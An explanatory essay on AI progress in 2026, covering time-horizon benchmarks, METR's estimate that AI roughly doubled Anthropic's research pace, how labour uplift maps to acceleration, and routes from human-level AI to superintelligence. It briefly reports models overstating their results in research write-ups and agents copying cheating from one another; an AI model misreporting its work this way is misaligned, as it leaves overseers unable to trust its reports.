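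Patel's main example is the transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models since 2017. Researchers had already found that attention, which lets a network weigh how relevant each part of a text is to the others, helped carry information across long passages. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas told Patel that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If so, inventing it required combining known ideas and testing the result, which is close to what AI now does in mathematics. Patel concludes that AI as good as the best human AI researchers is at most a couple of years away, and possibly a couple of months.

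Ord thinks people have concluded too much from the proofs. More possible mathematical statements fit on one line of a journal than there are particles in the observable universe. A machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond, but tried them in no particular order, would not reach the unit distance problem before the stars burned out. Mathematicians somehow find good questions without working through the bad ones.

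Ord also estimates how much of a theorem is already contained in the question it answers. If a theorem takes 100 bits to write down, the yes-or-no question contains 99 of them, and the proof adds only the last one. This estimate counts the length of the statement and ignores the difficulty of the proof, so it doesn't show that asking the question was 99% of the effort. But it does explain why a powerful prover still needs direction. Ord adds that the greatest advances opened new fields, such as probability theory, and that there is very little evidence that AI can do this, though he doesn't claim that it never will.

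Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium problem without being able to ask powerful questions. This is a good argument against the view that important results require that ability, but mathematicians had spent more than a century preparing the question. Ord compares choosing questions in mathematics to choosing hypotheses in science, and AI research needs the same skill. A laboratory can try thousands of small changes to a training recipe, but someone has to decide which measurements count as improvement and which changes are worth an expensive test. Experiments also give slower and less certain results than a proof checker.

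METR has tested something close to this skill. For the November update, it asked models to design new AI evaluations that its researchers could use, and the staff judged none of the designs useful. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal reports some improvement on the design task, where every model was "clearly below the bar" a year ago and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar". There were too few tasks of this kind to fit a trend.

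### Real jobs and long projects

Paid work seldom comes with complete instructions and a scoring program. The Remote Labor Index, published in October 2025 by the company Scale AI and the non-profit Center for AI Safety, tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed in fields such as animation, architecture and data analysis. The best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of them. The result is more than a year old, and capabilities have risen a great deal since.

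More recently, in *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's employees do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards Epoch applies to people. The best models, Fable 5.1 and Astra, averaged 65%. In November, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two newest leading models, and none met the standard for an employee. A model that scores 65% can still save someone a lot of time. But if a report meets two-thirds of its requirements, a person has to find and fix the rest, and finding the faults may take nearly as long as doing the work.

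In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), the writer and investor Ramez Naam tried to measure the gap between AI's performance on benchmarks and on real work, using data from OpenAI and Google on tasks their own staff had given to AI. The 80% time horizon was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine at Google. Extrapolating from METR's chart using the same models' capability-index scores gave horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. If the horizon on real work also doubled every 3.6 months, it would make up a 33-fold gap in about a year and a half, but Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than this between June and October.

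The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. One side of the comparison is an extrapolation, and some staff requests may be impossible because a file is missing or the instructions contradict each other. If a tenth of the tasks were impossible, a model would need to complete 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall, which would sharply lower its 80% horizon even though its ability was the same. METR expected horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, and had found that agents did worse on messy tasks. Naam also had no comparable data from Anthropic, which has not released any. Still, OpenAI acknowledges that its models do worse on its employees' real tasks than on METR's original suite.

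### Learning on the job and working with objects

A new employee who makes a mistake in the first week can usually avoid it by the third, but a language model can't learn from experience in this way because its parameters normally stay fixed after release. It can keep notes or search records of earlier work, which is enough for many tasks. But notes omit anything the model failed to record, and much of what an experienced worker knows is hard to put into words. Astra scored much lower on ARC-AGI-3 with notes alone, which shows how much can get lost.

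Developers could keep adjusting the parameters while the model is in use. The main difficulty is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on new material damages skills the network already had. Developers would also have to retest a model that changed every day and keep one customer's confidential information out of another's answers. These look like engineering problems that money and effort may solve, but no leading laboratory has shown a general solution in a product.

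Training data is scarcer for robots than for language models, because people had already written the text for pretraining, whereas somebody usually has to record a robot's movements specifically for training. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had not seen before, after training that included about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots doing housework. The robot still made frequent mistakes. Most definitions of AGI leave out physical skill, so a lack of capable robots need not delay AGI, though it would limit what an AGI could do outside an office or a data centre.

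### The case that the current approach is insufficient

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued on Patel's podcast in September 2025 that language models learn to imitate what people would say, whereas an intelligent agent has goals, acts, and learns from what happens next. A model gets no such feedback from the world during ordinary use, and on his account more text and more parameters will not provide it. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that human-level AI needs a *world model*, an internal simulation that predicts the results of actions. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to build such systems. Gary Marcus holds that language models reproduce patterns without reliably understanding what those patterns are about, and he expects them to keep failing in unfamiliar situations.

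These arguments and the recent evidence make a stronger case together than separately. Developers have found a method that works extremely well when a program can check the answers, but little of the work of running a company, a laboratory or a household can be checked that way. A model trained with this method could solve every well-posed problem in mathematics and still be unable to take over a researcher's job, which consists largely of deciding what to do and learning from how it went. On this view, the time-horizon chart measures progress on the kind of work that suits the method. Kapoor, who regards AI as "normal technology", said he was not surprised by METR's finding that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

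But the critics have a poor record of predicting particular limits. In 2022 LeCun said that text alone would never teach a model that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Language models were answering such questions correctly within about a year. In 2023 he argued that errors must ruin long answers. If each token has a probability *e* of making the answer irretrievably wrong, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays correct is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With *e* at one in a thousand, that is 37% for 1,000 tokens but only about one in 22,000 for 10,000 tokens. Agents now succeed at tasks that need far more than 10,000 tokens because they can recover from most errors, for example by running a test, seeing that something is wrong and fixing it. LeCun's formula may still be a fair warning about work in which nothing reveals the errors.

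Marcus has been wrong about mathematics in particular, and not only when he dismissed Schmidt's forecast. In 2022 he listed five things he thought AI would still be unable to do in 2029. One was to turn mathematicians' ordinary written proofs into a form that software can verify, and AI now does this for major theorems. Another was to reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description. AI writes far longer programs, but nobody has shown that they are reliably free of bugs. A third was to work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, and for now that prediction seems likely to hold.

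Sutton's objection has held up best. Reinforcement learning partly answers it by giving models consequences to learn from during training, but models still do not learn continuously from their work after training. LeCun's argument for world models also remains open, because answering questions about tables and cups well does not show that a model can handle them.

The main disagreement is over whether skill at tasks a program can check will carry over to other tasks. If it does not, developers will need a new method, and nobody can forecast when they will find one. Anthropic's models have improved on METR's design task, which suggests that some of the skill carries over, since no program can judge whether an evaluation is good. Naam's figures suggest that it carries over slowly. Present systems therefore fall short of a capable employee on work that takes judgement and accumulated experience.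 Their successes in mathematics are stronger evidence for an automated specialist than for a general replacement for people.

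## Measuring how much AI already speeds up AI research

AI that falls short of a capable employee can still speed up AI research, because much of that research is programming and testing that software can check. Estimates of the effect vary widely, partly because people use three quantities to describe it. The *share of work* is the fraction of research tasks that AI does, or of their output that it produces. *Labour uplift* is how many times as much work researchers or engineers get done with AI as without it. *Progress acceleration* is the rate at which AI capability is rising divided by an earlier reference rate. A company where AI does half the work might have a labour uplift of 2 and a progress acceleration of only 1.2.

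### From share of work to faster progress

Companies often quote the share of work done by AI because they can count it, but most of these counts cover only code. Epoch AI has tried to cover the rest with a list of more than sixty AI R&D tasks, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far current systems automate it.

If AI instantly did the tasks that used to fill half a researcher's hours, the researcher could get twice as much done, which is a labour uplift of 2. If those tasks had filled 90% of the hours, the uplift would be 10. The real uplift is smaller when people have to check the AI's work. Even if AI writes a high share of the code, the uplift may be small if nobody would have bothered to write that code by hand.

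Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines uplift strictly. A company has an uplift of 4 if it would be equally happy keeping its AI tools or giving them up for technical staff who did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. This is worth more than having four times as many staff, because a larger staff would have to coordinate more.

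Labour uplift is in turn larger than the progress acceleration it produces. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic, explains why in a November essay (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Effective compute is the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and better research mainly raises the second. On Genewein and colleagues' figures, compute grows 3.75 times a year and efficiency 3 times, so effective compute grows 11.25 times. To double that pace, effective compute would have to grow about 127 times in one year. If training compute still grew 3.75 times, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow about 34 times, which would have taken 3.2 years at the old pace. Cotra's own assumptions give a slightly lower 2.5 to 3 years.

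Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter about equally, so the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Making algorithms improve 3.2 times as fast then takes about ten times (3.2²) as much labour. Combining this assumption with Genewein and colleagues' growth rates gives the following results.

| Labour uplift | Pace of algorithmic progress | Overall progress acceleration |
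|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.4× | 1.2× |
| 4× | 2× | 1.5× |
| 6.5× | 2.5× | 1.7× |
| 10× | 3.2× | 2× |

The square root is only a guess. If the pace rose with labour to the power 0.7, doubling overall progress would take an uplift of about 5, and with a power of 0.3 it would take nearly 50. Cotra adds that faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing just to hold progress at its new pace.

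### How a capability index works

To measure progress acceleration, METR and others rely on capability indices such as Epoch AI's, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It can compare old models with new ones, although the old ones never took the newer tests, because it uses item response theory, a method that examiners also use to compare pupils who sat different papers. A common version of the formula is

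*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *d*)))

Here *p* is the model's expected score on a benchmark, θ is the model's capability, *d* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A computer finds the values of θ, *d* and *a* that best fit all the known scores at once.

Suppose *a* is 1 for two benchmarks, one easy and one hard. An old model scores 50% on the easy one and a new model scores 50% on the hard one, so each model's capability equals the difficulty of the benchmark it took. A third model takes both and scores 88% on the easy one and 12% on the hard one, which puts it 2 units above the easy benchmark and 2 below the hard one. The new model is therefore 4 units more capable than the old one, although they have no test in common. Epoch AI then rescales the units to make the numbers convenient.

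Anthropic has its own version of the index, called AECI. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online explainer, it combines Epoch AI's public data with Anthropic's own, covering about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. The two datasets overlap so little that AECI scores are not directly comparable with public ones. Analysts look for acceleration by fitting two straight lines that meet at a break point, then dividing the slope of the later line by that of the earlier one.

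The ratio depends on uncertain scores. Epoch AI gives the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 134.3, with a range from 129.9 to 138.7. At 14 points a year, that range covers more than seven months of progress. When models answer nearly everything correctly, a few faulty questions can noticeably change their scores, because in the formula above, going from 98% to 99% counts for as much as going from 50% to 67%. The ratio also depends on the choice to fit two straight lines. When Epoch AI tests for acceleration, it also tries a single line and several curves that steepen gradually.

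### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

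METR found that Anthropic's AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The new rate is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15.

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty within one version of the analysis. Other reasonable versions gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

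METR also guessed that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. Taking 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 gives an acceleration from AI of about 1.7, the same figure that the forecasters behind *AI 2027* adopted. METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers described "signs of life".

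Readers cannot check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". According to Bot Mutiny, the removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it removed the information because it could help other developers go faster. METR writes that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

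METR had some independence from Anthropic. It took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work, and it could disclose how much its conclusions relied on redacted evidence. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review their work. But Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities, and METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

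Anthropic had commercial reasons to care about the result because it was preparing to sell shares to the public, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Rapid progress attracts investors, but also regulators. Three months earlier, the company had presented its own figures cautiously. In its public risk report that August, it said AI had greatly sped up its research but had not doubled its pace. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. The company reportedly thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a true figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought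 it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for such acceleration.

### Other explanations for the steeper slope

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist objects to METR's attribution in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The best ECI score across all companies began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Almost all of that change came from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's showed no similar acceleration at the time. Anthropic's rate of improvement doubled about a year later and then stayed roughly constant, as OpenAI's had. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because agents were still poor in 2024. Anthropic may therefore just have gotten the gains from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did.

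This would help explain why METR's ratio falls to 1.4 when other developers are included, since OpenAI's acceleration then makes the earlier trend steeper. It also fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. The timing fits less well because Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before the break. However, it may have greatly expanded the training only later.

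METR had the data to test this idea. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's description of that data, which included separate measurements for pretraining and reinforcement learning and the training compute used in each domain. METR still concluded that AI was the main cause of the current pace. That should count against nostalgebraist's explanation, but outsiders cannot judge how much without seeing the data.

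Another possible explanation for the bigger gains is model size. Anthropic's Mythos belongs to a larger family than its earlier flagship, Opus, and a larger model can produce a one-off jump that looks like a steeper trend. Mowshowitz accepts that there was a case, based on public models alone, for a single jump at Mythos with no other change in pace. The unreleased models in METR's data make that much harder to argue because they continue the steeper trend. Mowshowitz reports that including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

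In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph using only the largest model family available at each date, and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fit the data well. If AI accounted for 80% of that increase in slope, it would have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.5.

### What the companies measure themselves

Google DeepMind did not find an acceleration like Anthropic's in its own data. The laboratory said in October that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and the laboratory credited this to more compute and organisational investment.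 FutureSearch notes that Argon's model card lists Google's warning levels for both automating and accelerating AI research as "not reached".

These findings do not necessarily contradict Kavukcuoglu's remark in late November that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the laboratory's gains. Google had released several stronger models in the intervening weeks, and "a major factor" could mean many things. AI assistance might also be keeping the index rising steadily while new ideas get harder to find. If Google's researchers had a labour uplift of 2, the table above implies an overall acceleration of only 1.2, which would be hard to detect in an index with such uncertain scores.

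OpenAI's September figure of 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday shows heavy use of agents but doesn't give a reliable estimate of labour uplift. The uplift would be 4.1 if an hour of agent time were worth an hour of a researcher's, but agents work faster than people on some tasks, waste time on others and often need human help.

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's software as in 2024. The company said this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, nevertheless tried to infer a labour uplift from the figure. Every standard economic model he tried gave an uplift above 2, assuming each line of code was as useful and as concise as before (Kwa, 2026). Others at METR disagree with his assumptions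 and conclusion.

The estimated uplift depends on coding's share of research work and on how much of the extra code is useful. Suppose research output is proportional to the amount of code raised to the power *s*, where *s* is coding's share of the work, and the other inputs do not change. Eight times as much code then multiplies research output by 8^½, or about 2.8, if coding is half the work, and by 2 if it is a third. If AI needs twice as many lines to do the same job, the amount of useful code is only four times as large, and the uplifts fall to 2 and about 1.6.

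By late September, Anthropic's published estimate of progress acceleration had reached at least 1.5, in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the technical report released with the model). METR's result six weeks later was higher, but not by a wide margin. It surprised people who had relied on outside evidence more than those who had read Anthropic's documents. Mowshowitz points out that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected an acceleration of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

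### Why people misjudge their own speed-up

Researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them can be a misleading measure of labour uplift, as a METR experiment showed in 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in software they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Afterwards the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken about 20% longer with it (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). They probably paid less attention to the time they spent writing instructions, waiting and fixing AI's mistakes than to the typing it saved them.

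That trial used tools from February to June 2025, which are long obsolete, so the slowdown it found is now weak evidence of how AI affects programming. The developers' error in judging their own speed is more useful. They underestimated how long their tasks took by about a third. If developers made the same error today, they would report a threefold speedup when the true one was twofold, though nobody knows whether the error has stayed the same size.

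METR started a larger trial in August 2025, but many developers refused to take part because they would have to do half the tasks without AI. Those who benefited most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, which would make the trial understate how much AI helped. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who volunteered. Some developers now ran several agents at once, so the time spent on any one task was hard to define. Becker and colleagues concluded that the data did not reliably measure how much AI currently speeds up developers.

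As randomised trials became more difficult, METR returned to surveys and worded the questions more carefully. Its results published in May (METR, 2026) distinguished the speed of work from its value. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. The difference makes sense because people use a fast tool on tasks that were not worth doing before. When asked the same question about different dates, respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and predicted 2.5 for March 2027. METR still saw reasons to doubt the size of these figures.

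METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in February to argue that its model could not automate research. METR judged that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small and the questions were crude and poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". By November, according to Cotra, Anthropic staff were informally reporting an uplift of about 12. Cotra finds it striking that this is close to the 10 calculated from METR's assessment. The agreement would be more impressive if the reports came from a proper survey and the calculation depended less heavily on the square root. If the staff overestimated by the same factor as the developers did in 2025, the true figure would be about 8.

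### Testing AI on research without human help

Controlled experiments avoid self-reports by giving AI a research problem and grading what it produces. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-developed one they had never seen. Each could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models, which already knew of the human method, did better but still did not fully solve the problem.

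The overstated write-ups could matter as much as the low scores. A researcher who receives many promising reports but cannot trust them has to repeat much of the work, which reduces the time saved by agents that run experiments quickly.

Sayash Kapoor and others who expect slow automation have long complained that benchmarks leave out the open-ended part of research. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* makes this argument about evaluations in which a program can easily verify success. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested agents with a method they call shadow evaluation. They took two papers that researchers had submitted to a leading conference but not yet published, so that no model could have read them. They gave agents each paper's central question, six days and thousands of dollars of compute, then asked the paper's original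 authors to judge the result. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original authors rejected both results.

The authors' expertise makes them good judges, but they may favour their own approach to the question, and two papers are a very small sample. The experiment took place in July or earlier, before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Still, its result agrees with Epoch AI's and with METR's observation inside Anthropic. Agents can do most of the building and testing, but they are much worse at deciding what to build and judging whether it worked.

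These experiments measure what AI achieves alone, whereas labour uplift depends on what people achieve with it. An agent that cannot choose a good research question may still be extremely useful to a researcher who can. If engineering used to take three-quarters of a researcher's time and agents now did all of it, the uplift would be 4, even if the agents failed every test of independent research.

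### Readings that fit the evidence

An uplift of about 3 or 4 at Anthropic would fit most of these results. By the calculation based on Cotra's model, this uplift would make overall progress 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast. The rest of the steeper slope could come from the larger Mythos models and from Anthropic expanding reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. Google could have a smaller effect that its index is too imprecise to show. Agents' failures on open-ended research would also fit, because an uplift of 4 still leaves people doing a quarter of the original work.

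METR's central estimate implies a stronger effect. If AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast, the same calculation requires an uplift of about 6.5, so the work AI cannot speed up used to take no more than about 15% of researchers' time. That is hard to reconcile with how badly agents choose and judge research, but labour could matter more than the square root implies, or Anthropic's unreleased models could be much better at this than the ones outsiders have tested. METR's team saw evidence that nobody else can discuss, and most of its staff on the project found a doubling likely, so an AI contribution of 1.7 remains quite plausible.

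Two more extreme views fit the evidence poorly. If AI made no difference to the pace of research, METR would have to be wrong about Anthropic despite its access, and Kavukcuoglu would have to be wrong about Google. METR also did not find AI making major contributions without people, as it would have if AI were already running the research by itself.

The next year of scores should help distinguish the remaining explanations. If Anthropic merely caught up with OpenAI's earlier change in training, its index should keep rising by about 29 points a year, or slow down. If AI is the main cause, the index should accelerate again as the models improve, and so should the scores of other laboratories that use similar agents.

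## Routes from human-level AI to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to ASI.

| Route | How it could lead to ASI | What is hardest to predict |
|---|---|---|
| More scale | Developers train larger models on more data or let them compute for longer | How much ability each increase buys |
| A new kind of algorithm | Researchers extend or replace present methods | When someone will find it, and what it will need |
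| Large groups of AI systems | Many AGIs divide up work that none could do alone | Which problems groups are good at |
| Recursive improvement | AI systems do AI research and so produce better AI systems | Whether the gains grow or shrink with each round |

Developers can pursue all four at once, but forecasters have a long series of measurements only for the first.

### What software can do that people cannot

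Developers have the complete code of an AI system, so they can copy it, pause it, speed it up and move it to another machine, none of which is possible with a person. Training an engineer takes years, whereas a 500-gigabyte model can cross a 100-gigabit-per-second connection in 40 seconds, and its stored memories can go with it. A company could let one AGI spend a month learning a country's tax law, start 10,000 copies in the week before the filing deadline, and stop them afterwards without losing anything.

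Copies can also pool what they learn. During training, 1,000 copies can work on different tasks while the training program calculates how each copy's experience should change its parameters, then averages the changes and applies the result to every copy. People, by contrast, have to put what they have learned into words for others to read. But copies deployed today have fixed parameters, so they can share only notes and records.

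Records can also mislead a model when they leave out information the decision-maker had. For example, a model trained on the decisions of doctors who had seen unrecorded test results may learn to prescribe confidently without learning to order the test. Genewein and colleagues cite work showing that observing someone else's decisions is not always enough to learn to make good ones.

Biology also has some advantages. A brain runs on about 20 watts, while an Nvidia H100 chip draws up to 700. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence argues that people form deep, general ideas partly because they take in and give out information so slowly, and that machines without this constraint may never need to form them. Today's models do use human concepts, but they learned them from human text.

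More compute increases software's advantages but does not by itself fill gaps in ability. Current models, for example, can read several books in seconds but still cannot replace a capable employee.

### From 100,000 workers to 62.5 million

A developer with more compute can train a larger model, let it think for longer, or run more copies. The first two bring diminishing returns. Toby Ord, speaking to 80,000 Hours, called the link between compute and error in pretraining a "pretty bad scaling relationship". Genewein and colleagues say that longer thinking stops helping today's models fairly soon. Doubling the compute does, however, double the number of copies a developer can run.

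*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that the number of AI workers the world could run is growing about 25-fold a year. At that rate, it doubles every eleven weeks. Human research capacity grows by about 5% a year, according to the forum essay *The next decades will plausibly be completely insane*, so it takes about 14 years to double.

Suppose a company can run 100,000 human-level AI workers today. The table compares MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate with two slower rates based on Genewein and colleagues' figures.

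| Yearly growth | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 25×, as MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate | 2.5 million | 62.5 million |
| 10×, the growth of effective compute | 1 million | 10 million |
| 4×, from cheaper running alone | 400,000 | 1.6 million |

In all three rows, the company keeps running the same kind of worker. If it switched to a more capable model that needed ten times as much compute, it would have a tenth as many workers.

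Even the original 100,000, running day and night, would work as many hours in a year as 420,000 people working 40-hour weeks. Genewein and colleagues' test for ASI, with a group of 30,000 experts, requires 300,000 expert-years of work in one year. The company would therefore have enough hours from the first day, but not necessarily an ASI.

One reason is that many ordinary workers do not add up to an expert. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest chess player, beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on each move over the internet. The team, advised by strong young players, played much better than its typical member and gave Kasparov an unusually hard game, but it still lost.

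The other reason is that some steps have to wait for earlier ones. If a share *s* of a job must be done in sequence and *n* workers can divide the rest perfectly, they finish faster than one worker by a factor of

1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*)

Under Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use for programs that run on many processors, the steps that must be done in sequence limit how much extra workers can speed up a project. If those steps make up 5% of the work, 100,000 workers finish almost 20 times as fast as one, and 62.5 million are barely faster than that. To go faster, a company would have to speed up each worker or find a method with fewer sequential steps.

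Millions of AI workers would be most useful on jobs with many separate parts. Genewein and colleagues mention a project in which OpenAI's systems found, confirmed and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. This work divides well because each agent can examine one part of the code without waiting for other agents to finish theirs.

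### What experiments with groups of agents have found

The most systematic comparison of single agents with groups is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, alone and in four kinds of group. Agents in the first kind worked separately, in the second they talked to one another, in the third they reported to a coordinator, and in the fourth they talked to one another and reported to a coordinator. Each group had about the same total computing budget as the single agent.

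| Test | One agent | Best kind of group | Worst kind of group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Fixing software faults | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

Results were mixed on a sixth test, which covered command-line work, and the average effect of using a group across all six tests was close to zero.

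The records of individual runs explain the two extremes. In the financial test, one agent studied news and regulation, another read company filings and a third looked at operations, and then a coordinator combined their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent could make a wall by looking up the recipe, placing the material and crafting it. The group assigned one agent to research the recipe, which could be looked up instantly, and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did necessary work, and the messages between agents used up computation that the group needed for planning.

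Kim and colleagues estimate that using a group of agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds at about 45% of the tasks. This estimate is rough, since their equation explained only 37% of the variation in results that weren't used to fit it. They also report that agents working separately amplified errors 17-fold, compared with about fourfold under a coordinator. These figures are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures caused. Groups failed only 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents.

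Despite its size, the experiment provides limited evidence about the company with 62.5 million workers. Its groups had at most four agents, and because the compute budget was fixed, each agent in a group had less computation than an agent working alone, whereas the company would add compute along with workers.

Other studies have tried larger groups. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that performance rose and then fell as agents were added, while token use grew with the square of the group's size. In logic and abstract algebra, going from one agent to eight cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1, an older model, by about 27%, because repeated or conflicting arguments distracted the agents. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative* (2026), doubling a group to 20 agents usually raised the number of tasks completed but reduced efficiency, from 99.8% to 73.2% for Gemini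 2.5 Pro and from 95.4% to 46.8% for OpenAI's o3-mini.

Better organisation recovers some of the loss. *From Debate to Equilibrium* (2025) reports little gain from adding agents beyond four under one coordinator, but nine agents with three coordinators and a central model above them did 18.1% better than three agents with one coordinator. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) also found that structured coordination helps limit communication overhead.

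If each coordinator could manage only four subordinates, a hierarchy of 62.5 million workers would need 13 levels, and a misunderstanding could enter at any of them. With 100 subordinates each, four levels would be enough. Genewein and colleagues think AGIs might need only such shallow hierarchies because they can exchange information so quickly, and a software chief executive could in effect talk to every employee. Alternatively, agents could buy and sell services in a market, where prices would coordinate much of their work.

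Identical errors are harder to organise away. Suppose *n* workers each estimate the same quantity, and the correlation between any two workers' errors is ρ. Averaging their answers is then only as accurate as averaging

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. If ρ is 0.1, 100,000 workers are worth about ten independent ones, and so are 62.5 million. Copies of one model are likely to share many errors because they have the same parameters. Giving them different instructions may reduce the correlation, but Genewein and colleagues regard most specialisation in today's groups as superficial. Agents can also pick up bad habits from one another, including cheating.

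Shared errors matter much less when a program can check answers, because then only one worker has to find the correct one. Groups should therefore do best in mathematics and programming, where single models are already strongest.

Most of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may cooperate better. The company Kilo tested GPT-6 Astra before the model's launch and found that groups of agents did better on hard problems at lower total cost. The agents shared their findings, avoided repeating work and stopped once one of them had the answer. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weak because Kilo has its own agent-swarm software to promote.

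On present evidence, a large group of AGIs would be superhuman at work that divides into many checkable parts. Nobody has shown that it would also be superhuman at making a long chain of difficult judgements.

### A new kind of algorithm

Genewein and colleagues distinguish gradual extensions of today's methods from a change of paradigm. Many researchers are already working on extensions, such as models that keep learning after release and models that handle much longer texts. A transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones. For a million tokens, one round of this takes about 500 billion comparisons, and doubling the length quadruples the number. Newer designs such as Mamba instead update a fixed-size summary as they read, which takes only a million updates for the same text, but the summary can lose details that matter later.

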